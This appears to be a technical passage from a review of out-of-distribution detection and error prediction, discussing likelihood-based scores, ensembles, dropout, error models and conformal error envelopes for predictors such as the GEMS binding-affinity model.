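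The test needs batches because the NLLs of single inputs vary widely. If a protein family's NLLs averaged one standard deviation below L_typ, a single complex would look normal, but the mean of 25 independent complexes would be about five standard errors below it. The test might therefore flag the carbonic anhydrases as a family, but it could not identify which of their predicted affinities to distrust. It would also work poorly on a batch that mixed familiar and unfamiliar complexes. Kirichenko and colleagues add that it fails whenever unfamiliar data have the same distribution of likelihoods as the training data.

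*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that other researchers blame errors in the density model, not typicality. The needle example suggests that both explanations may be partly right, because a tiny error in probability can be an enormous error in density. The paper's method transforms an input into noise and tests whether the result fits the expected Gaussian. This test uses information that the density discards, because the density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin. A noise vector with a visible pattern can therefore have the same density as one without. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues could recognize the outlines of digits in the noise that a flow produced from images of digits.

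Some other methods also use values computed inside the density model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most existing remedies for reducing everything to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the separate likelihoods computed inside the model but, like the typicality test, evaluates batches of inputs.

### Comparing two densities

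A *likelihood ratio* compares the density model with a second, more general one. The score is log b(x) − log q(x), where b is the density under the second model, so an input is suspicious if the general model assigns it a higher density. As long as both models describe the same coordinates, switching from ångströms to nanometres doesn't affect the score, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

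Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor as the general model. A compressor that stores an image in k bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so their score is the NLL in bits minus the compressed size. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, subtracting the compressed size raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736. Even 0.736 is too favourable, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with the flow's own training images, and part of the difference comes from the flow having already seen those. In the same comparison, CIFAR-10's test images had an AUROC of 0.618 instead of the ideal 0.5.

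Another method, by Ren and colleagues, trains the second model on randomly altered copies of the training images. The copies are meant to keep the background but lose the content, so that the ratio of the two models' likelihoods depends mainly on the content. Detection depends heavily on the type of alteration. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021), a ratio based on blurred copies detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.947, while one based on random changes reached 0.050. With blurring, the AUROC was 0.995 when the house numbers were darkened to a fifth of their brightness and 0.312 when they were brightened by 80%.

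Kamkari and colleagues propose a different correction that uses the *local intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the density model spreads out around an input. It is 2 for the pancake and 1 for the needle. Their method accepts an input only if both its likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high enough. They compared this double threshold with ratios, both where likelihood alone fails and where it works. Each column heading lists the training data first. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

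| Model and score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CelebA | SVHN / CIFAR-10 | SVHN / CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Flow, compressor ratio | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Flow, altered-copy ratio | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Flow, double threshold | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
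| Diffusion, likelihood ratio | 0.829 | 0.553 | 0.326 | 0.357 |
| Diffusion, double threshold | 0.944 | 0.648 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The ratios did better than likelihood where it failed, but much worse where it already worked. One reason is that a ratio ranks inputs perfectly only if b is the density of the unfamiliar inputs, so choosing b means guessing what those inputs will look like, and a guess that suits house numbers may not suit faces. The diffusion ratio in the table is also Kamkari and colleagues' adaptation of a method that did better in its original form.

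The double threshold avoided this damage, but its AUROC is a best case. For each false-alarm rate, Kamkari and colleagues chose the pair of thresholds that caught the most unfamiliar images, which a user could not do without labelled examples of such images. Even so, the AUROC was only about 0.65 for faces with the models trained on CIFAR-10.

Kim and Yoon's remedy is to add noise to the input before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images that look less like the training data. They set the amount by comparing the image's features from a pretrained network with those of the training images. Noise raises entropy, and a standard deviation of only about 0.01 was enough to separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the likelihood depends on the image only through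 the amount of noise, which is set by feature similarity, so one could use the similarity directly and leave out the density model.

### Following the path to noise

Graber and colleagues try to correct complexity bias with 18 measurements of the path that a complex follows from clean data to noise. They expect unfamiliar complexes to take longer and less regular paths, because the diffusion model has learned less about the regions they cross. Some measurements describe the path's shape, such as its length relative to a direct route. Others capture stiffness (how sharply the velocity differs between nearby states) or energy (the sum of velocity times displacement over all steps). The rest include sudden bursts of movement, acceleration, and how closely changes in position and atom type are linked.

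With the log-likelihood, this makes 19 features, which they condense into the 15-dimensional summaries for their two kernel density estimates, one for familiar complexes and one for unfamiliar ones. The table shows how well the result separates each test set from the training data.

| Test set | AUROC | Test complexes flagged | Training complexes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 0.963 | 91% | 1% |
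| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.951 | 94% | 2% |
| HSP82 chaperones | 0.939 | 86% | 9% |
| Urokinase-type activators | 0.888 | 67% | 9% |
| Protein kinases | 0.842 | 71% | 22% |
| Oestrogen receptors | 0.754 | 65% | 27% |
| CASF2016 | 0.708 | 32% | 11% |
| Transporter proteins | 0.639 | 30% | 10% |

The carbonic anhydrases were the worst case for likelihood and one of the best for the classifier, but the classifier had been fitted to other carbonic anhydrases. For each test set, Graber and colleagues split the unfamiliar complexes into three parts, fitted the second density estimate to one, chose the threshold on another, and tested on the third. They describe the method as completely unsupervised. The diffusion model is unsupervised and the method needs no affinity labels, but the classifier needs examples of the family it is meant to detect, which a user who meets a new family doesn't have. The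 AUROC of 0.951 therefore measures how well the classifier detects more members of a known family.

The labelled examples might have been enough even without the path features. A density estimate fitted to carbonic anhydrases can use unusually high likelihoods to identify this family, which a simple threshold on the NLL cannot do. The log-likelihood was the most informative of the 19 features. Size could also explain part of the result, since the energy sums over all atoms and so tends to be lower for small complexes. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the transporter proteins have by far the largest ligands and were the hardest to detect. Graber and colleagues report no AUROC for likelihood or atom count alone, so we cannot tell how much the path features contributed.

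The comparison has another weakness, also present in Serrà and colleagues' experiment. The familiar complexes came from the diffusion model's training data, so the classifier may partly have learned to distinguish complexes in that data from complexes outside it. A stricter test would fit the second density estimate to six families and test it on the seventh, using familiar complexes that come from the training distribution but were not used in training. It would also compare the score with GEMS's errors.

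### Inputs altered by an adversary

A link between likelihood and error on natural data describes how often a likely input has a large error when inputs arrive at random. An adversary who can query both models can instead search for an input with a low NLL and a large error, and needs to find only one. If such inputs make up a millionth of the training distribution, they hardly affect any correlation or error rate measured on a test set, but a search can still find them.

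Badly predicted inputs with high likelihood may also be close to almost every natural input. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 contains only 0.005% of the volume of a ball of radius 1.01. Points spread evenly through the larger ball would almost never fall in the smaller one, yet all of them lie within 0.01 of it. Fetaya and colleagues use this geometry to construct a counterexample for models of the joint density of inputs and labels. Their model can be arbitrarily close to the data distribution and still misclassify points in the inner ball. An adversary can move almost half of all inputs into that ball with a tiny change. The likelihood rises as they move, so no threshold on the NLL would detect them.

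Ordinary screening can unintentionally have a similar effect. Suppose a chemist scores ten million candidate complexes, keeps the million with the lowest NLLs, and selects the 100 with the highest predicted affinities. If GEMS greatly overestimates the affinity of one in 10,000 of the complexes kept, about 100 have such errors, and they could fill most of the final list.

Results on adversarial images depend on whether the attack is designed to evade the detector. Shao and colleagues detected standard attacks from the density of a classifier's features, with AUROCs between 0.76 and 1.00, but those attacks were designed only to change the classifier's answer. Fetaya and colleagues also tried attacks that had to keep the likelihood above the detection threshold. One of these succeeded every time against their CIFAR-10 models and never against their models of handwritten digits. They suggest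 that the attack had to pass through images that blend two classes, and that only the digit models correctly gave those images low likelihoods.

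## Comparing likelihood with the predictor's own uncertainty

A separate density model takes time to train, and its likelihoods can be misleading for simple inputs. Many predictors already provide signals of their own uncertainty, such as how much a prediction changes when part of the network is switched off. A density model is worth training only if it helps predict errors that these signals miss.

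### Signals from inside the predictor

An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately, from different random starting points or on different parts of the data. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere, so the spread of their predictions measures uncertainty. GEMS already consists of five models, so its spread could be computed without any more model runs, but Graber and colleagues use only the average prediction.

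The spread of an ensemble's predictions does not measure errors that all its members share. Suppose each member's error is b + d, where b is the same for every member and d varies between members with standard deviation s. The spread estimates s, but the average of M members has a root-mean-square error of √(b² + s²/M). With b = 1, s = 0.2 and M = 5, the error is 1.00 but the spread is about 0.2. The spread would still not measure b if the ensemble had more members.

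*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) fits an ensemble to a curve that varies slowly in some places and quickly in others. The ensemble has plenty of data but fails to match part of the curve, and its members still agree there. The fast wave in the toy problem would probably have the same effect, because networks that all predict about 0 agree.

*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets random activations to zero, and this method keeps it on during prediction, runs the network several times and takes the variance of the outputs. Suppose the last layer computes ŷ = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ from activations hᵢ, and dropout removes each activation with probability r and divides the others by 1 − r. The variance is then

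(r/(1 − r)) Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ².

The predictor's variance depends directly on the size of the activations and only indirectly on the density of the training data. If unfamiliar inputs produce smaller activations in the later layers, as Kang and colleagues found, their variance could be smaller than that of familiar inputs, when a user needs it to be larger.

*Rate-In* searches for the dropout rate, for each input and layer, that destroys about 10% of the information passing through the layer. It estimates this loss from the correlation between activations before and after dropout. The assumption is that unfamiliar inputs tolerate less dropout. Graber and colleagues' score is the sum of the variance of 30 predictions, 0.3 times the variance of the rates across layers, and 0.2 times the share of the permitted search steps used. Only the first term has units, so expressing affinity in other units would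 change the balance between the terms. The search also takes a lot of compute, up to 600 passes through GEMS for one complex, with six layers, up to 20 steps per layer and five passes per step. Like ordinary dropout, Rate-In can miss wrong predictions that barely change when activations are removed.

*Embedding distances* measure how far an input's embedding is from those of the training inputs. Graber and colleagues tried five detectors on GEMS embeddings. One averages the distances to the nearest training embeddings. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures distance from the mean embedding, scaled by how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. The other three are standard anomaly detectors. Like feature densities, all five miss errors caused by a property the embedding leaves out. They also miss errors from noisy labels or a hard task when the training data contain similar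 inputs.

### Recognizing withheld protein families

Graber and colleagues compared Rate-In and the embedding detectors with their diffusion detector, which combines the likelihood with path features. The table gives the AUROC for separating each test set from familiar complexes.

| Test set | Diffusion detector | GEMS embeddings | Rate-In |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 0.963 | 0.922 | 0.859 |
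| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.951 | 0.728 | 0.337 |
| HSP82 chaperones | 0.939 | 0.659 | 0.439 |
| Urokinase-type activators | 0.888 | 0.928 | 0.664 |
| Protein kinases | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.581 |
| Oestrogen receptors | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.541 |
| CASF2016 | 0.708 | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.639 | 0.919 | 0.741 |
| Average | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.576 |

These numbers measure how well each score recognizes withheld protein families, not how well it predicts GEMS's errors. For example, Rate-In's 0.337 for the carbonic anhydrases suggests that GEMS's predictions were more stable for this family than for familiar complexes. Rate-In's low uncertainty was correct if those predictions were also accurate, but a dangerous failure if they were poor. Graber and colleagues conclude that probing a predictor's stability is inferior to the diffusion approach, but the table supports this only for recognizing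 families. Testing how well each of the three scores ranks individual complexes by error would show which one best predicts failure.

The comparison is uneven even as a test of recognition. The diffusion detector had examples of the family it was meant to detect, whereas the embedding detectors learned only from familiar complexes. On the other hand, the embedding column shows the best of five detectors for each test set, chosen by AUROC on that same set, which favors the embeddings. A fairer comparison would fit the same pair of kernel density estimates to the embeddings as to the path features.

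Graber and colleagues also ran Rate-In on the validation set. This set comes from the training distribution, so an ideal detector would have an AUROC of 0.5, and Rate-In's was 0.503. They report no validation result for the diffusion detector, although it would show how much of that detector's AUROC comes from recognizing complexes the diffusion model had trained on.

The predictor's own representation worked better most clearly on the transporter proteins, with 0.919 against 0.639. One possible reason is that only GEMS receives features from protein language models. If the pockets look ordinary but the proteins do not, the diffusion model lacks the relevant information. The carbonic anhydrases show the reverse pattern, so flagging a complex when either score is high might catch both families. This would also raise more false alarms, since two scores that each flag 5% of familiar complexes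 can together flag up to 10%.

### Large errors on the wave equation

Raonić and colleagues trained a new version of their wave-equation model with a dropout rate of 0.1, then compared how well three scores detected large errors. In the table, "samples" means random probes used to estimate the divergence for the joint likelihood, and passes with random dropout for the other two scores.

| Score | Samples | Seconds per input | AUROC | Accuracy |
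|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood | 32 | 0.211 | 0.955 | 0.873 |
| Joint likelihood | 2 | 0.020 | 0.955 | 0.869 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32 | 0.028 | 0.526 | 0.407 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2 | 0.002 | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Rate-In | 128 | 0.240 | 0.809 | 0.742 |
| Rate-In | 32 | 0.150 | 0.816 | 0.762 |
| Rate-In | 2 | 0.120 | 0.714 | 0.693 |

In the original wave experiment, about 32% of the test samples had large errors, so accepting every prediction would have been 68% accurate. If the share is similar here, Monte Carlo dropout did no better than giving no warnings, Rate-In did about eight percentage points better at its best setting, and the joint likelihood did 19 points better.

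Dropout's AUROC unexpectedly fell from 0.642 to 0.526 as the number of passes rose from 2 to 32. More passes give a more precise estimate of the variance, which should improve the ranking of errors if the variance is informative. Either the variance had little to do with the errors, or the implementation behaved differently with more passes. This result alone does not justify dismissing dropout in general.

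The likelihood is fast to compute because Raonić and colleagues solve the probability-flow ODE in a single step, using only four velocity evaluations. One step from clean data to noise probably approximates the density only roughly, so ranking errors well may not require an accurate likelihood. The times exclude training the diffusion model. In the original experiment, the model's log-likelihoods stayed near zero for the first 150 epochs and levelled off only after about 400.

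This comparison doesn't include an ensemble. The joint likelihood partly measures disagreement with a second predictor, so a simpler alternative would be to train another ordinary predictor and compare its predictions with those of the first.

### When a useful signal adds nothing

We can train a model to predict errors from several signals. DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), a method by Lahlou and colleagues, fits such an error model to the predictor's errors on examples the predictor wasn't trained on. The error model's inputs can include the log-density of x and the variance of the predictor's outputs. Subtracting an estimate of the label noise from the predicted squared error leaves the part of the error that more data or a better predictor could remove. If the labelled examples include cases where unusually high likelihoods are suspicious, as they were for the carbonic anhydrases,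 an error model can learn this too.

Repeated measurements make it possible to estimate the squared error without the label noise. If two labels y₁ and y₂ for the same input have independent noise with mean 0, then (y₁ − ŷ)(y₂ − ŷ) equals that error on average. Johnson and colleagues use pairs of labels in a similar way for classification.

A signal can be correlated with error and still add nothing to an error model. Suppose a linear model predicts the logarithm of the error from the ensemble spread s. Adding the NLL raises R² by

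(r_eL − r_es r_sL)² / (1 − r_sL²),

where r_eL is the correlation between log error and NLL, r_es the correlation between log error and spread, and r_sL the correlation between spread and NLL. If r_es = 0.5, r_eL = 0.4 and r_sL = 0.8, the gain is exactly zero, because everything the NLL reveals about the error is already in the spread. If r_sL is only 0.2, R² rises from 0.25 to 0.34. So the correlation between NLL and error can't tell us whether the density model is worth adding.

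*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) studies this problem for image classifiers. It applies six mild changes to an image, such as a two-degree rotation or slight blurring, and checks whether the predicted label and its probability stay the same. For convolutional networks on unaltered images, this consistency score detected errors with a mean AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for the classifier's highest class probability, which doesn't require running the classifier on the changed images. Adding label stability to a logistic model that already used this probability and the *margin* (the gap between the two highest class scores) changed performance by only 0.001.

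They also prove that no score using consistency can have a higher AUROC than the best score from the classifier's raw outputs alone if, among images with identical outputs, the changes affect correctly and incorrectly classified images in the same way. This condition nearly held in their data. At a fixed margin, the size of the change in the outputs predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515.

Consistency helped when the predictor's confidence was misleading. It separated clean images from adversarially altered ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the highest class probability. It also helped on noisy images, but that gain did not extend to kinds of alteration absent from training.

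Likewise, density can improve the best possible error model only if inputs with the same predictor signals but different densities have different errors. This seems most likely for unfamiliar inputs that the predictor treats as familiar, such as some of the house numbers in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

### Controlling for what the user already knows

A signal may also look useful because it correlates with something the user can already observe. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) handles this problem well. Its diffusion model predicts a physical system step by step, either forward or backward in time. The model predicts i steps forward and then i steps back, and the round-trip error is the difference between the result and the true starting state. Computing this error doesn't require knowing the true future.

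Prediction error and round-trip error both grow with the number of steps, so they would be correlated even if the round-trip error carried no information about a particular prediction. Scheinker therefore fitted a second calibrator in the same way, using only the number of steps as input. Both calibrators predict a distribution for the logarithm of the prediction error. The test used 50 new simulations of a magnetized fluid, with 98 prediction lengths each. In the table, the loss is the average negative log-density of the true log errors under the calibrator's predicted distribution, and the last column gives the factor within which 68% of the predicted errors matched the true errors.

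| What the calibrator knows | Loss | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prediction | 1.44 | – |
| Number of steps | 0.38 | 1.41 |
| Round-trip error | −0.62 | 1.14 |

The round trip improved the loss by 2.06 over a constant, but the number of steps alone accounts for 1.06 of this. The remaining 1.00 is a large gain, which for Gaussian log errors corresponds to reducing their unexplained spread by a factor of about 2.7. Rejecting the 20% of predictions with the highest expected errors lowered the mean error by 15%, compared with 5% when the calibrator used only the number of steps.

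The control also showed where the signal was not useful. For a turbulent mixing layer, the correlation between round-trip error and true error at a fixed number of steps was only 0.11, so the number of steps alone was nearly the best guide to the true error. On a Navier–Stokes benchmark, a calibrator that used only the number of steps was slightly better calibrated than one based on the round trip.

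Scheinker also compared the round trip with the spread of five random predictions from the same model. On familiar simulations the spread was the better signal, with a loss of −0.99. On an unfamiliar flow, the Orszag–Tang vortex, the spread after five steps was lower than for any of the 50 familiar simulations, so the vortex ranked as the safest case by spread but the most suspicious by round-trip error. This is only one flow, and the round trip's advantage shrank at intermediate prediction lengths, but it clearly shows that spread can miss an error. The round trip can also miss errors, because forward and backward errors can cancel.

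### Testing whether density improves an error model

For GEMS, the number of atoms is an obvious control. A test of the density model's added value could have four steps:

1. Collect complexes with measured affinities from several protein families that neither GEMS nor the density model trained on.
2. Fit one error model to the number of atoms, the spread of the five GEMS models and an embedding distance. Fit another with the same procedure, adding the NLL.
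3. Fit both on all families except one and test them on the remaining family, then repeat this for each family.
4. Compare the two models' losses and the mean GEMS error after each has rejected the 20% of complexes with the highest predicted errors.

Leaving out whole families matters because an error model could otherwise use the NLL to identify a family and predict that family's typical error from the training data. The number of families also limits what the test can show. Graber and colleagues withheld seven. If adding the NLL were equally likely to help or hurt in each family, independently of the others, it would help in at least six of them 6% of the time and in all seven less than 1% of the time. The count of improved families would therefore be convincing by itself only if the NLL helped in all seven.

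Another useful check is to repeat the test with the NLLs shuffled among the complexes within each family. If the shuffled values help as much as the real ones, the NLL carries information only about differences between families.

### Choosing a signal

How to use these scores depends first on how many labels are available beyond the training data. With none, a user can't check the scores, and they are best used to decide which inputs to measure first. With fifty labels, a rank correlation has a margin of error of about 0.28, which is precise enough to find a strong signal but not to choose between two similar ones. Fitting an error model with several inputs takes hundreds of labels, preferably from several populations.

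The choice also depends on how much access the user has to the predictor. A user who can only submit inputs and read the predictions can't compute embedding distances or use dropout, so the main options are the input density and, with labelled training data, the joint density or a second predictor. With full access, the spread of an existing ensemble and an embedding distance are the easiest signals to try, because neither requires further training. Dropout is nearly as easy if the network already uses it, but the wave-equation results are a reason to test it before relying on it.

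Training a density model makes most sense if it will serve several predictors, or if signals that are easier to obtain fail on unfamiliar populations. For a single, fully accessible predictor, it is better to try those signals first and keep the density model only if it improves error predictions on populations that the error model has not seen.

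## Fitting a monotone error envelope

A monotone error envelope converts the NLL into an upper limit on the error, in the units of the predictor's output, such as affinity. The reliability of the limit depends on the fitting method.

### What the envelope assumption requires

Graber and colleagues assume that there is a non-decreasing function φ with finite values such that

e(x) ≤ φ(L(x))

for almost every x from the training distribution, meaning that exceptions have probability zero. They then use φ to bound GEMS's error on inputs with ordinary NLLs.

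This assumption is much weaker than it looks, because we can construct an envelope from the errors themselves. Let φ*(l) be the largest error among all inputs with an NLL of at most l. Raising l can only add inputs to this set, so φ* never decreases. Each input x belongs to the set for its own NLL, so its error is at most φ*(L(x)), which makes φ* an envelope. It is also the smallest one, because any other envelope φ satisfies e(x) ≤ φ(L(x)) ≤ φ(l) for every x with an NLL of at most l, and so φ(l) ≥ φ*(l).

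An envelope therefore exists for every predictor with bounded errors, whatever the score. The assumption would still hold if we replaced the NLL with a random number. If the score and the error are unrelated, large errors occur at every value of the score, and φ* is flat at the maximum error. The assumption is informative only when someone shows that the envelope is *tight*, meaning well below the maximum error for many inputs and not far above the errors that occur there.

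The assumption requires only that the limit on the error be no larger for a more likely complex than for a less likely one. Graber and colleagues interpret it more strongly, as requiring this of the worst-case error itself. If the largest error is 2 at an NLL of 100 and 0.5 at an NLL of 110, a flat envelope at 2 satisfies the assumption but not their interpretation.

The smallest envelope can be flat even when the NLL and the error are strongly correlated. Suppose that, across a million inputs, the error rises steadily from 0.1 to 2 as the NLL increases, except that the input with the lowest NLL also has an error of 2. The rank correlation is almost 1, but φ* equals 2 everywhere. If the measured affinities contain Gaussian noise, errors have no upper limit and no finite envelope exists. A more practical envelope allows a small *violation rate* δ, the probability that a new input's error lies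 above φ(L(x)).

### The running maximum

The table contains 12 invented calibration points and three envelopes fitted to them.

| NLL | Error | Running maximum | Raised exponential | Limit by band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
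| 7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.35 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.67 | 1.6 |

The *running maximum* is φ* computed from the calibration set alone. At each NLL, it equals the largest error among calibration points with that NLL or lower, so only new points can lie above it.

A new input violates the running maximum if its error exceeds every calibration error at the same or a lower NLL. In other words, if we sorted the calibration points and the new point by NLL, the new point would set a record error. (An input with a lower NLL than all the others always counts as a record.) Now suppose the n + 1 points are *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Each of the n + 1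 points is then equally likely to be the new one, so

violation probability = (expected number of records among n + 1 points) / (n + 1).

Five of the 12 points in the table are records, at NLLs of 1, 2, 3, 9 and 11. If we removed each point in turn and refitted the running maximum to the other 11, only these five would violate it. The estimated violation rate is therefore 5/12, or 42%.

More calibration data helps, but how much depends on how the NLL is related to the error. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of records among n + 1 points is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration points this sum is 7.5, so the violation rate is only 7.5/1000, or 0.75%. If errors rise perfectly with the NLL, every point is a record and every new input violates the running maximum, however large the calibration set. Violations are therefore most frequent when the NLL is most informative, but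 they are then small because each new error is only slightly above its neighbour's.

Most of these small violations disappear if each rise in the envelope starts just after the previous calibration point, rather than at the point that causes it. A new input's limit then also takes account of the error at the next calibration point above it. In the table, only the points at 3, 9 and 11 would then violate an envelope fitted to the others, which lowers the estimate to 25%. With a perfect link, the violation rate falls from 1 to 1/(n + 1).

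A rising running maximum is also poor evidence that the NLL predicts errors, because a running maximum can never fall and tends to rise as it covers more points. Even if NLL and error are unrelated, twelve points set a new maximum 3.1 times on average, counting the first point, and at least five times in 13% of cases.

The formula above gives an average over all possible calibration sets. For a user's own calibration set, *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) proves a theorem about procedures that reduce a dataset to a few essential points. The theorem uses the number of essential points to bound, with high confidence, the probability that a new point would change them, provided that removing inessential points leaves the essential ones unchanged. Records satisfy this condition, and a new point changes the records exactly when it violates the running maximum.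 With ten records among 2,000 calibration points, the violation rate is at most about 1.1%, with 95% confidence.

### A shifted exponential

Graber and colleagues and Raonić and colleagues both fit a curve of the form

φ(l) = a·e^(bl) + c.

The local-average formulas give some reason to expect this shape. A three-parameter curve also needs fewer labels than estimating a separate limit at each NLL. It also extrapolates beyond the highest calibration NLL, although nothing guarantees the values there.

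Least squares on the 12 points gives approximately 0.26 + 0.025e^(0.32l). This curve estimates the typical error, and five of the points lie above it, so we have to raise it to get an upper limit. Raonić and colleagues compute each error's absolute distance from the curve and draw a band whose half-width is the 75th percentile of these distances. For the invented data the half-width is 0.24, and adding it to the curve gives the raised exponential in the table. Two points, at NLLs of 3 and 11, are still above it.

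Raonić and colleagues fit their curves to about 64 labelled test samples in each of three experiments. For NS-MIX, they took 11 from each of the six families of flows, and for humidity, 16 from each of the four regions. They report estimates for one random sample from each NS-MIX family:

| Family | Log-likelihood | Estimated error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian | 5.59 | 0.016 ± 0.022 | 0.012 |
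| Piecewise constant | 5.51 | 0.024 ± 0.022 | 0.020 |
| Shear layer | 5.48 | 0.027 ± 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Gaussian vortices | 5.47 | 0.029 ± 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Smoother sine waves | 5.26 | 0.097 ± 0.022 | 0.078 |
| Sine waves | 4.99 | 0.578 ± 0.022 | 0.451 |

All six true errors are below the upper end of the band, and the estimates are accurate enough to be useful, but a band of constant width doesn't suit them. For the Brownian sample, the margin of 0.022 is larger than the estimate itself. For the sine waves, the margin is far too small, and the true error lies 0.105 below the band. The ratio of true to estimated error varies much less, from 0.70 to 1.28, so multiplying the curve by a constant would work better than adding a constant to it.

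The curve is also steep at low likelihoods. Between the last two samples, the log-likelihood falls by 0.27 and the estimate rises sixfold. A mistake of 0.1 in the log-likelihood there would change the estimate by a factor of about 2, so noise in the divergence estimate affects the size of the limit more than the ranking.

The band isn't guaranteed to cover 75% of new samples either, because Raonić and colleagues calculate the percentile from the samples they fitted the curve to, and a curve usually fits those samples more closely than new ones. Raising the percentile to 95 for the wave equation captured nearly all the samples but made the band much wider.

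For GEMS, Graber and colleagues fitted five exponential curves to errors on the validation set, on CASF2016 and on six withheld protein families. Of 6,223 complexes, 75.8% had errors within the bounds of the curves, 8.84% above them and 15.39% below them. Only the errors above the curves, from about 550 complexes, violate an upper envelope. The assumption allows no exceptions, so these curves don't satisfy it, though a higher envelope could.

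The violation rate may not be the same on new complexes, for several reasons. Graber and colleagues fitted the curves to as many as 500 complexes from each dataset, so roughly half of the 6,223 complexes may have been used to fit the curves they were then compared with. Protein kinases make up about two fifths of the total, so the overall rate could hide a much higher rate in a small family. The total does not include the carbonic anhydrases, whose NLLs are misleadingly low. About three quarters of the complexes come from withheld families, whereas the assumption concerns the training distribution. The curves also describe variance-scaled errors, so they don't give a limit in units of affinity for a new complex.

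A fitted curve can still be scaled into an envelope with a guarantee. Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling*, divide each error on fresh labelled examples by any positive estimate of its size, choose one of the largest ratios, and multiply the estimate by it. Scaling an exponential in the NLL this way keeps it monotone. If the original curve was poor, the multiplier is large and the envelope is loose, but the guarantee holds.

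### A conformal quantile in each band

*Conformal prediction* sets the limit by rank and makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. If n calibration errors and one new error are exchangeable and have no ties, the new error is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so it is at most the k-th smallest calibration error with probability k/(n + 1). With 99 calibration errors, the new error is at most the 95th smallest with probability 95/100. Ties can only increase this probability. Roth gives the full argument in the draft textbook *Uncertain*.

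For coverage of at least 1 − δ, k is (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up. If k is greater than n, no calibration error is large enough and the limit is infinite. A finite 95% limit therefore needs at least 19 calibration points. With exactly 19, the limit is the largest calibration error.

The predictor and the density model must both be fixed before the calibration errors are calculated. The limits are valid however bad these models are, but bad models make them wide. The calibration complexes and the new one must also be exchangeable. The argument fails if the calibration complexes come from familiar proteins and the new one from an unfamiliar family, unless reweighting can correct for the difference. It also fails if a chemist keeps only complexes with very high predicted affinities, because the selected complexes no longer resemble the calibration set.

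A single error limit for all inputs would ignore the NLL. Suppose errors are Gaussian with mean 0, and their standard deviation is 1 for the half of the inputs with lower NLLs and 3 for the other half. The 95% limit on the absolute error over all inputs is 4.93. Errors exceed it on 10% of the high-NLL half and almost none of the low-NLL half, where a limit of 1.96 would give 95% coverage. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes the same problem for predictors that sometimes lack part of their input. A single limit fell between the limits suited to the different combinations of available data and was wrong for each.

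The usual solution is *Mondrian conformal prediction*, which calculates a separate quantile for each category of input, in this case each band of NLL. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) confirms that coverage then holds within each category, as long as the examples are exchangeable. The user has to choose the categories in advance. According to *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (2026), this includes fixing the edges of any bins before scoring the calibration examples. This is easy with the NLL, because choosing the edges requires only a separate set of unlabelled inputs.

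In the invented data, edges at 4.5 and 8.5 give three bands of four points. The largest of four errors covers a new one with probability 4/5, so the 80% limits are the largest errors in each band: 0.6, 0.5 and 1.6. These are not monotone, so we take a running maximum, which raises the middle limit to 0.6 and gives the last column of the table. Any error under the old limit is also under the raised one, so every band still has at least 80% coverage.

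The running maximum makes some limits looser than necessary. If one band happens to have an unusually high limit, every later band gets a limit at least that high, and this becomes more likely as the number of bands grows. More bands also mean fewer points in each. *CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (2026), which divides patients by how uncertain a model is about changing their medication, notes that K strata reduce each calibration sample to 1/K of the total, which makes the quantiles more variable. With 300 labelled examples, three or four bands are a reasonable choice, whereas 15 would leave each band with barely enough points for a finite 95% limit.

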